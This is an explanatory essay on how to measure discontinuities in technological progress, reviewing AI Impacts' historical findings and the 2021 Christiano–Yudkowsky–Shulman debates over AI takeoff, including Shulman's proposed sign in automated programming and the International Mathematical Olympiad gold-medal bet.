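# The next discontinuity in AI progress: candidate milestones, from automated programming to AI research, and how to recognise them

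## What counts as a discontinuity in progress

A discontinuity in technological progress is a single advance that achieves at once what would have taken years on the earlier trend. Many technologies improve in small steps, so extending the trend line from past results gives a fair idea of next year's. Occasionally, a result is far above that line. Forecasters disagree about which pattern artificial intelligence (AI) will follow, and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the question at length in 2021.

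Whether AI progress is discontinuous matters mostly because it affects how much warning societies get. They have some time to adapt if AI improves steadily, but very little if a far more capable system appears within weeks. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that this worry had led several researchers at AI Impacts to search history for sudden technological leaps. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, founded the project. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* links a discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that could do the intellectual work people do) with the chance that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage. The likelihood of a discontinuity also affects what is worth studying. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous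 progress investigation* (2015) argues that if a jump is likely, it makes more sense to ask how to prepare for one and what would give warning of it than to ask when present trends will reach human level.

### The measurements

Showing that a result broke a trend requires a series of measurements. A model's loss is its average prediction error, which training reduces. Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the part that makes an AI agent run.

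A model's results can improve for different reasons, which are easy to confuse. A developer can raise a benchmark score by giving an unchanged model a better harness. Or the developer can use ten times the compute on a familiar method and get a lower loss, much as everyone expected. Neither is the discovery of a better method, though all three may look alike on a chart of scores.

### Converting a departure into years

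AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with the choice of a metric, because a technology has no single trend. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, one could measure the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries.

The researchers then fit a baseline trend against which to judge a new result. They assume the trend is a straight line or an exponential (growth by a constant percentage) unless the data clearly have another shape. They use the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the period they consider relevant.

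Next comes the conversion into time. In their own illustration, a metric stood at 600 units at the last reading, five years earlier, and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units amount to 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years really did pass, the discontinuity is 95 years. For a straight-line trend with rate *r*, the size of the discontinuity is

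(new value − last value) / *r* − years elapsed.

For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. Because the calculation subtracts elapsed time, a century of stagnation followed by a jump equal to a century of progress counts as a discontinuity of zero years. AI Impacts also excludes metrics that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first scooter would be infinitely many years ahead of the previous trend.

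AI Impacts calls a departure of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large. Size alone can mislead, because if the old data are sparse or noisy, some new point will eventually land far from whatever line the researcher drew. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity robust only if the result also lies clearly outside every plausible continuation of the past trend, which it presents as a matter of the researcher's judgement.

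An invented example shows what the procedure separates. Three metrics, in arbitrary points, have each followed a regular course up to year 5.

| Year | One-time jump | Change of slope | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 40 |
| 4 | 140 | 140 | 80 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 160 |
| 6 | 300 | 180 | 320 |
| 7 | 310 | 210 | 640 |
| 12 | 360 | 360 | 20,480 |

In the column with the one-time jump, the metric gains 10 points a year, then 150 in a single year, and then returns to its old rate. The jump packs 15 years of progress into one year, so it is a discontinuity of 14 years. The next column shows a change of slope, which some writers call a kink. This is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a sudden rise in level. In the first fast year the metric gains 30 points, or three years of progress at the old rate, which puts it only two years ahead of the old trend. But the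 faster rate persists, so by year 12 this metric has caught up with the one that jumped, and it leads from then on.

The doubling metric gains 160 points in year 6, which is more than the jump, but it stays on trend because it had doubled every year before. Someone who extrapolated a straight line from years 3 to 5, at 60 points a year, would have reported a discontinuity of about 1.7 years only because they had assumed the wrong curve. AI Impacts applies the same distinction to the idea that AI might speed up AI research. Each step in that feedback loop would come only a little faster than the one before, so strictly speaking there would be no discontinuity, although people living through a fast enough version might not notice the difference.

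When the year-6 result comes out, nobody has the later rows, so a score of 300 could be a one-time jump or the first point on a much steeper line. AI Impacts doesn't change the baseline trend after one surprising point, and it generally accepts a new, faster trend only after two in a row. Anyone who has to make a decision in year 6 can't wait for the second point.

### What the historical search found

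The April 2020 version of the investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts counts ten events that produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century in at least one metric, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) classes only five of those 53 as robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends that were too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

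One of the ten is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858. Until then, messages between New York and London went by ship, which took over a week at best. The cable failed within weeks, and while it worked, a 98-word message took 16 hours. Even so, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the gain for a very short message at 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

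Nuclear weapons were another discontinuity. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram had gone from roughly half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The result is very robust, since the figure stays above three thousand years if one assumes a linear trend or leaves out early gunpowder.

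Jumps and changes of slope are also hard to separate in the historical record. Grace found a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, in 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress, and the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

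Of the 38 trends, 32% contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, and on average such events supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because the researchers went looking for jumps and took up the cases for which they could find data. They gathered about ninety suggestions from a Facebook question, a Quora question, personal contacts, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs and a public offer of bounties, which Discover put at $50 to $500 per strong example.

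The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a less biased figure in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He judged, mostly after reading each one's Wikipedia entry, that 19 showed a discontinuity and that 12 of those were big. He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. His sample is better than AI Impacts' but his measurements are worse, so each estimate partly makes up for the other's weakness. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that eight of the technologies appeared in both studies and that AI Impacts had found three of them discontinuous, though eight cases are too few to settle much.

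### The AI metrics, and a problem with the unit

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. The first is image recognition, measured by the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. Every entry in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years if one extrapolates the raw error rate, four with its logarithm and six with its reciprocal. The last two are arguably fairer, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But all three estimates rely on only two earlier competitions, which is very little data for a trend.

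The other series is the rating of the top chess program on a Swedish association's list. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds progress from 1984 to 2018 so regular that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out, and part of it came from faster computers that the association introduced at the same time. Progress was smooth even around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov and the press treated it as a turning point.

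Two short series from before large language models are weak evidence about AI today. Researchers at AI Impacts wrote that no argument they had seen convinced them that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the low base rate for all technologies suggests, and that they considered the question open.

The ten-year threshold is also harder to reach when a metric is already growing fast. On the doubling metric in the table, a ten-year discontinuity in year 6 would need eleven years of growth at once, a value 2,048 times that of year 5. In the discussion under *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter imagined a secret American project that had spent about $1 trillion on AI while the leading projects of the time cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, this ten-thousandfold increase equalled slightly under four years of progress. Such a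 project would surely have shocked the world, yet it would not have met AI Impacts' threshold. For AI, departures from trend of even one or two years deserve attention.

### How the metric creates or hides a jump

Nuclear weapons show no sign of a leap in explosive power when it is measured per dollar instead of by weight. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, against about $10,400 for a ton of TNT itself. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The telegraph cable's advantage also depends on what is measured, since a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

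The size of a discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following the steeper curve that fits the Royal Navy's largest ships.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, offers two reasons why progress might be smoother on what people care about most. One is that a project that is a great bargain this year was probably a good bargain last year, so somebody would have done it then. She concedes that the bomb doesn't really fit this, since a few years before its use even physicists mostly thought it impossible. The other is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about, and so find many small ones. Later data tend to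 support her view. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for everything else.

It would be convenient to conclude that one should watch a broad, smooth measure and ignore the rest. Model loss is such a measure, and so, for benchmarks, are indices that merge many test scores into one. A commenter on Sempere's essay objected to exactly this. The example was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that another participant had called an almost central case of continuous progress, because its prediction error fell about as earlier models implied. Even so, the objection runs, a model can continue the trend in prediction error and still be a discontinuity in reasoning or in writing code. No single dimension is the one that counts, and a jump in any strategically significant dimension would matter. (The commenter did not think that GPT-3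 was such a case.)

A harsher critic in the same discussion doubted that continuity means much. The critic argued that with enough hindsight and enough variables, one can find a smooth trend behind nearly any development, and that it is little comfort if a few specialists saw the trend at the time. The critic's example was large ships, whose progress would not have seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

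Both objections hold against anyone who infers from a smooth curve that nobody will be surprised. But if people may choose any dimension after the event, they will always find one that jumped. AI Impacts gives the deliberately silly example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which rose sharply when her household found the cheapest shop. The objection about strategic dimensions is therefore best read as requiring forecasters to say in advance which dimension matters and why.

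### What to write down before the event

A prediction that could settle a dispute of this kind needs six elements on paper before the result is in:

1. The metric, in enough detail that two people would take the same reading. For a benchmark this includes the harness and the number of attempts.
2. The baseline trend, meaning which past results it rests on, what shape it has and what it implies for the coming years.
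3. The size of departure that would count, in years or months ahead of that trend.
4. The cause. A jump that comes from a hundredfold increase in spending is evidence about budgets, and it tells us much less about whether methods improve suddenly.
5. A deadline, without which a failed prediction is merely early.
6. A judge, together with resolution criteria: the rules, fixed beforehand, that decide whether the prediction came true.

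Grace describes a historical jump for which someone could have filled in much of this list beforehand. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out very fast to travel far. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, ignoring air friction and the curvature of the Earth. In 1945, the fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list for that crossing managed 288 knots. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so an observer of both trends could have predicted that rockets would one day bring centuries' worth of progress at once in the speed of delivering weapons across the ocean. The Soviet R-7 missile made this jump in August 1957, at about 10,000 knots and some 500 years ahead of trend. A successful test flight would have been good enough evidence that the jump had happened. The deadline would have been difficult to set,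 because it depended on how long the rocket trend kept its pace.

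## The sign named in 2021: a sudden gain in automated programming

In a series of online chats in September 2021, a few researchers tried to agree on an event that would show whether AI would advance smoothly or in leaps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the chats later that year. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expected a sudden leap to general intelligence, with catastrophic results. Christiano also expected very fast progress, but thought it would be mostly continuous. Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano on this question, joined them on 21 September, and MIRI published his part of the discussion as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*.

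The sign came from an argument about economics. Shulman had gone through the American economy sector by sector and thought AI could automate large parts of it without running into regulation, so he expected a lot of economic value to appear before AI reached human level. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay normal until shortly before AI destroyed the world, in which case economic output would give no useful warning. So he asked Shulman what could happen soon, well before any change in output, to make him think "oh no I'm in the Eliezerverse", the group's nickname for a world that works the way Yudkowsky thinks it does. Shulman answered "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems". The Putnam is a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America.

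Shulman attached a condition, which was that the kinks must not come from scaling up inputs. They would have to come from a local discovery with much more impact than the jumps people had seen from things like Transformers. (The Transformer is a neural-network design from 2017 that underlies today's large language models.)

Shulman excluded gains from increased inputs because they can look like breaks in progress when plotted by date. When researchers keep a model's design fixed and train larger and larger versions of it, the loss falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. Shulman pointed out that such laws had held across eight or nine factors of ten. If a laboratory suddenly spends a hundred times more on compute, it will get a much lower loss, which looks like a break on a graph of loss against time but lies further along the same curve on a graph of loss against compute. A better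 method produces a different curve, and researchers can measure the gain as compute saved. If the old method needed 100 units of compute to reach some loss on programming problems and the new one needs five, the discovery is worth as much as a twentyfold increase in compute.

Yudkowsky accepted the sign with reservations. He hadn't expected Christiano to see it as separating their views, and he doubted that a sharp drop in loss required anything much bigger than Transformers. He agreed that huge kinks were much more likely if he was right than if Christiano was, but his view did not require them. He also said he wasn't predicting them for the next three years in particular, though he thought they became more likely as the end drew near.

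Shulman didn't explain why he picked programming and the Putnam, but his survey of the economy suggests a reason for picking programming. He had put the software industry at close to half a trillion dollars and called the internals of software development almost wholly unregulated. Many people therefore have a strong incentive to improve automated programming, and no regulator would hold back the results. On his and Christiano's account of progress, jumps should be rarest in such a field. Competition mathematics is a weaker test of that account. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, Christiano guessed that formal mathematics was somewhere in the middle of the range of useful things AI could do, and perhaps lower, so a jump there should trouble him less than a jump in programming.

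### Many small discoveries

Shulman's case for smooth progress starts from the law of large numbers. If thousands of researchers are looking for improvements and there are many to find, their combined progress will be fairly steady. This averaging would fail if a few enormous ideas accounted for most of the gains, but he thought the record of past technology, including computer science, shows that good ideas are not that concentrated. He did expect progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems began to improve AI hardware and software, but he said an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

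Shulman was answering Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who couldn't see what ships and bridges had to do with AI. Bensinger argued that it is a fact about the world whether some algorithm, different from current methods, can do science at a human level on modest hardware. He saw no reason why a universe with such an algorithm should have more sudden jumps in bridge length than one without it. In his reply, Shulman treated the historical record as evidence about how useful ideas are distributed in general, including in AI. This works as a starting estimate, but Bensinger thought the general record hardly matters once one looks at the particular technology and at how much human intelligence changed the world.

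Christiano also argued that a team can make giant improvements if it is large compared with everything previously spent on a problem, while a small team has to get lucky, which happens less often as the field grows. He cited AlexNet and the Transformer as big wins by small groups, but he thought the Transformer was a much smaller win than AlexNet and expected later ones to be smaller still. He said he would be very surprised if, in a few years, a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute.

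Yudkowsky thought he would easily win a bet on that, and asked whether the Transformer itself would have passed. Christiano guessed that it probably wouldn't have, then checked the original paper. The saving appeared to be about a hundredfold for English-to-German translation and closer to tenfold for English-to-French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view, though only one data point among many. He kept his prediction and added that if teams of ten or twenty people were still getting hundredfold speedups over the previous best as transformative AI approached, the world would be very different from the one he expected.

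They had better numbers for the game of Go. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a break in the trend, and Christiano estimated its size. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had made 16 years of progress in about five, putting it 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano then subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware the program used during play, and a bit more because playing against versions of itself tends to inflate a program's rating. That left seven to nine years, but his overall best guess was about ten.

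AI Impacts' category of moderate discontinuities begins at ten years, so Christiano had conceded one by the usual measure. His defence was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did, and he expects jumps in that situation. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman said that he had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee, largely because of the earlier trend in Go and DeepMind's enormous increase in spending. That bet was a success for trend-following, although beating Lee required a far smaller lead than AlphaGo's successor went on to build.

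### Nearly all the parts and none of the result

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. On 14 September, he and Christiano had discussed *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay in which Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but nowhere near 10% of their impact. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping flint axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also do the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear plant. Since natural selection adds genes, and not too many of them, he concluded that some small design changes must open up a great many domains at once, and that AI researchers may come across one.

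Christiano had anticipated this in his essay. He argued that evolution was selecting for reproductive fitness, not usefulness, and that a trait can change very quickly when nothing is selecting for it. People who build AI will be selecting for usefulness, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had given a reason why the curve for AI might differ from the one for primates, but had assumed by default that it would be smooth instead of working out its shape.

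Shulman had looked for a less mysterious explanation for the human brain. In rodents, brain mass grows with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.6, while in primates the power is about 1.1. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore requires about 40 times the brain mass in rodents but only about 13 times in primates. Primates may owe part of their success to this ability to gain neurons with less added mass, rather than to a special algorithm. Shulman leaned towards this reading but admitted that nobody had conclusively shown it.

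Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a difficulty for Yudkowsky. She took his position to be that the decisive innovation came somewhere between dinosaurs and the primates or birds, and that it let their brains scale better. She asked why AI could not already have had its equivalent, with neural networks in the 1960s or with backpropagation, the standard way of training them, in the 1980s. This is a serious objection, because if the key innovation came long before chimpanzees and humans split, the difference between them was mostly a matter of scale, and the rest of AI's development might be too. Yudkowsky answered that an event can be abrupt without any unprecedented ingredient, just as the Wright Flyer, the first successful aeroplane, did not need a new kind of steel that floats.

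Yudkowsky gave other examples in which most of the components produced far less than most of the result. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none flew at even a fifth of its speed. He knew of no earlier paper that had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and launched a currency with a tenth as many transactions. He said AlphaGo contained little that was new in AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. He concluded that one can always find some continuous quantity behind an invention afterwards, but that it needn't be the quantity anyone cares about.

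Cotra, answering the example of the Flyer on Christiano's behalf, argued that the first flight was a leap in height flown, which almost nobody had been trying to improve. The first aeroplane did nothing for a measure that a whole industry works on, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and a long period of investment followed before aircraft mattered to travellers. Christiano thought that the important moment for AI would resemble those later years of investment more than the first flight. Bensinger objected that how bad a first version is depends on the physics of the technology. He was still asking about Christiano's reading of the Wright brothers on 23 September, in a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues.

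Bensinger is right that we can't learn from the history of aviation how good the first general AI will be. But the history of industries is more relevant to programming than to general intelligence, because so many people are already trying to automate programming and measuring their progress. A sudden gain in automated programming would count against Christiano and Shulman by their own standards, so it is a better sign than the invention of something with no market and no previous measurements.

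### Where a field ends

The argument from crowded fields works only if we can tell which fields are crowded. When the transcripts came out, one commenter objected that this depends on how broadly a field is defined. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers began, although flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group made a startling advance in AI using some Technology X, a defender of the theory could always say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, and so make the theory fit any jump.

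Christiano replied that he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art on a task people care a lot about, which could be as broad as making money. Because he defined the test by task, a discovery that nobody else was working on would still count against his view if it suddenly wrote much better software than everyone else's systems.

He also described how he thinks new technologies usually arrive. A new approach starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In a small area nobody pays attention until it pulls ahead, but in a big area people begin to invest in it well before then, at a significant fraction of what the old approach receives. An observer then has a continuous curve for each approach and can estimate when the two will cross. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. He wrote in 2021 that deep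 learning was still useless for virtually all tasks, but that he expected it to overtake people and other software in a huge range of them relatively soon.

The two-curve picture is persuasive as long as both curves are public. Christiano himself acknowledged that a private project might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. Its developers would see steady improvement in their own data, while everyone else would see a jump. He thought such cases were becoming rarer.

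The commenter worried instead that the forecast would fail once a new method overtook the old ones. A new idea may be only slightly better than the old methods when it first beats them, yet lead to faster progress from then on. That change of slope would still make a ten-year extrapolation of the old trend badly wrong. Christiano partly agreed. He thought AI was reasonably likely to become fairly different over 20 years, but rather unlikely to do so over five. Their views were closer than they first sounded, because much of the disagreement was about how far ahead one can predict.

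The same commenter also doubted that having many people in a field makes its progress smooth. Perhaps the causation runs the other way, and fields with many small, valuable improvements attract many people because they reward ordinary effort. If so, big industries progress smoothly because fields of that kind are the ones that grow large, and a field could go on having large jumps even after investment in it rises. Neither Christiano nor Shulman had evidence that would separate the two explanations. That would require cases in which investment rose sharply for a reason outside the field.

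A possible counterexample came from machine translation, which Christiano had used to illustrate his view. He had said that if DeepMind beat Google's translation researchers by a factor of ten in compute the following year, it would count significantly against his view. In the comments on the transcript of Shulman and Yudkowsky, a reader suggested DeepL, a small company whose translations he found noticeably better than those of Google Translate, although Google had far more data, computers and staff. Asked for an independent comparison, he looked through several papers and found one that favoured Google, one that favoured DeepL and one that rated them level. Commenters also disagreed about whether Google was putting much research money into translation. It therefore remained unclear whether DeepL was better, how much compute it had saved, and whether the field was crowded. It is worrying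 that nobody could supply these facts about one of the most heavily used applications of AI.

The commenter who first raised the boundary problem objected mainly to Christiano's apparent confidence. Christiano replied that he put about 30% on a fast takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling within a single year before it has doubled over any complete four-year period. (Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.) He put perhaps 10 to 20% on the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined. He initially said that his definition of a fast takeoff was strict enough to exclude any plausible historical precedent. He withdrew that claim after another commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents, from roughly the time of the agricultural revolution, in estimates of world output, though he distrusted the estimates.

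### Agreement about everything until the end

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined the chat on 22 September, suspected that there was little to test. As he understood it, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on basically everything up to the point where Yudkowsky expects whatever gives AI its impact to go suddenly from nothing to something, so any bet that separated them would be settled only when it was too late to collect. A reader of the published transcript answered him.

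That reader compared Shah's summary with Shulman's sign and thought there was some truth in both. Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence has a core, and that AI will become vastly more capable when somebody finds it. He also believes that sudden discoveries are common in technology at large. The first belief implies nothing about narrow progress before the core is found, so Shah was right about that. The second weakly implies that trends, even trends in loss, should break more often during that time. A huge, sudden gain in automated programming would therefore support the second belief directly and the first only indirectly.

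This helps to explain why Yudkowsky wouldn't promise that the sign would appear. It also means that the sign's absence would be much weaker evidence than its appearance. Suppose the probability that we are in Yudkowsky's world starts at 20%, the top of Christiano's range, and that over some period the sign has a 30% chance of appearing in that world and a 5% chance otherwise (both chances are invented). If the sign appears, the probability rises to 60%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 16%.

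The group tried to find something firmer to bet on, and Cotra proposed betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would break upward from the trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but foresaw trouble over what counted as a break. He also thought that both sides would look at the same past data and make the same forecast, each convinced that the data fitted his own theory. This frustrated Christiano, who said that if his own way of reasoning did badly in practice, as Yudkowsky believed, it ought to do badly on some future result.

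Christiano and Yudkowsky considered using a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, as a test. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy reached sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if the end was a long way off and 40% if it was within about five years. Christiano would not have found such a proof very surprising, so it could not serve as the test they wanted.

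Programming came up again in this search, in a form that fits Christiano's theory better than Shulman's version did. Christiano said it would clearly favour Yudkowsky's view if AI systems could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving those systems was still small. He also said he would be surprised if a clever idea, rather than more computing, made the difference between a system that failed and one that was significantly better at self-contained programming tasks. By this test, an excellent AI programmer alone would not support Yudkowsky's view, because a company that got one by spending tens of billions of dollars would have done roughly what Christiano expects.

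### What Shulman's sentence left open

Of the six elements that a testable prediction needs, Shulman gave the cause most clearly, saying that it had to be a discovery and not a larger budget. That was a good criterion, but an outsider would find it hard to check. As Yudkowsky remarked, nobody is likely to retrain an expensive model by the old method just to show how much compute the new method saved. Christiano suggested a rough substitute, which is to compare the new model's lead over its competitors with the estimated improvement that a tenfold increase in model size normally brings.

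The word "local" is also open to interpretation. Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about how researchers learned to train very deep neural networks, a history they both knew well. Yudkowsky credited one big insight, keeping the training signals from exploding or dying out as they passed through the layers, while Christiano credited the combined effect of several modest improvements from different places. They would presumably also disagree about a future gain in programming if it had a similar history.

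A more serious problem is that a loss graph for programming could show either how well a model predicts the next piece of existing code or how often it fails to write a program that works. The failure rate could drop sharply while prediction improves only slightly, because that slight improvement might remove just the errors that had been making whole programs fail. Yudkowsky expected this sort of divergence. He told Shulman that he could imagine benchmark results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's next language model, continuing along the graph without the model seeming much smarter in conversation. Shulman expected the two to keep moving together. If Yudkowsky is right that the familiar curves can stay smooth while real ability doesn't follow them, a leap in programming could happen without any kink in the loss graph, and people relying on this sign would miss it.

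Shulman also did not define a baseline for judging whether a gain is sudden. Scaling laws provide one for a fixed design, but designs change. Cotra observed that past trends in software progress already include innovations such as the Transformer, so extending those trends assumes more such innovations. Another innovation as large as the Transformer would therefore be roughly in line with those trends, even though it would break from the scaling law of any single design.

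The size of the change is also unclear. The word "kink" suggests a change of slope, but Yudkowsky took Shulman to mean sharp drops, and Shulman didn't correct him. The comparison with Transformers doesn't settle the size of the drop either, because nobody had looked up that evening how large an effect the Transformer had.

Converting compute savings into years of progress gives some idea of the possible range. Shulman cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, which he thought a little too fast. At that rate, a fourfold saving equals about 2.7 years of algorithmic progress, a tenfold saving 4.4 years and a hundredfold saving 8.9 years. Rising budgets make the overall trend faster, so each figure would be smaller if measured against that trend. Christiano said a fourfold saving would very much surprise him in a few years' time. He found a hundredfold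 saving for the Transformer in its best case, which is close to Shulman's own example of drastically jumpy progress, ten years of gains in one. A discovery that cut the compute needed for programming by a factor of 20 would therefore clearly count against Christiano's forecast but might still fall short of Shulman's sign. This leaves room for disagreement about whether reasoning models or later results on Putnam problems fulfilled the sign.

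Yudkowsky declined to give a deadline. His older bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Bensinger had brought up, did have a date, since it was on whether the world would end before 2030, but Yudkowsky had said in 2017 that the bet was kind of a joke. He and Christiano were later more specific about an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, stating their odds and a date in advance.

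Nobody appointed a judge or wrote resolution criteria, and the omission mattered within six weeks. On 3 November Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a new system that learned to play Atari video games from limited experience. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view of modern AI, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same problem. Shah read the headline figure as an improvement of 1.7 or 1.8 times on the previous best score, corrected himself to 2.7 or 2.8 times, and still didn't find it crazy. Yudkowsky replied that they should look at how much more experience the previous best system would need to catch up, rather than the ratio of scores, and he had emailed one of the system's developers to find out.

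## Mathematical Olympiad gold: a milestone with odds stated in advance

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for which they could state different odds and a date. The IMO is a yearly contest for pre-university students. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants receive gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

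Yudkowsky and Christiano stated their odds in an exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if AI began solving theorem-proving problems in 2023 and won gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. When someone mentioned that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave gold by 2025 a chance of about 8%, Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano raised his estimate to just under 4% for gold by the end of 2025. He then looked through ten past contests and imagined how a very impressive automated prover would have done. Gold seemed unlikely in four of them, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in two. He had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold.

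Christiano published the final odds in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability of an AI winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests, and Yudkowsky gave no probability for that.

### How the bet was scored

Christiano scored the bet in bits of credit rather than money, by comparing the probabilities he and Yudkowsky had given to the actual outcome. He took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% and his own as 8%.

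- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

One bit is a factor of two. Someone who trusted both men equally beforehand would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much if the period ended without one. Christiano would have to win seven or eight bets like this to make up for losing one. This is fair, because he put his chance of winning at 92%. But by their own odds, neither man could expect to learn much. Yudkowsky stood to gain 0.05 bits on average, and Christiano 0.04.

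One reader thought even the factor of two was far too much, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested about 1.05 instead. Christiano basically agreed and moved the passage about weights to a footnote.

He also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his other views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. If an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, both probabilities would rise, but by less.

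### What would count as gold

Yudkowsky and Christiano never quite agreed on which event they were forecasting. They started from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing set of rules for AI entrants, which required developers to release their system as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky rejected that condition because it concerned what companies choose to publish. He stood by his 16% for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which someone might show on past problems that the system had not seen. Christiano didn't care about open source either, but he kept the Challenge's requirement that the AI exist before the contest it enters.

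The difference mattered to people betting on the outcome. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on the prediction site Manifold, was to pay out if either man acknowledged a success. Early in 2025, traders argued over whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

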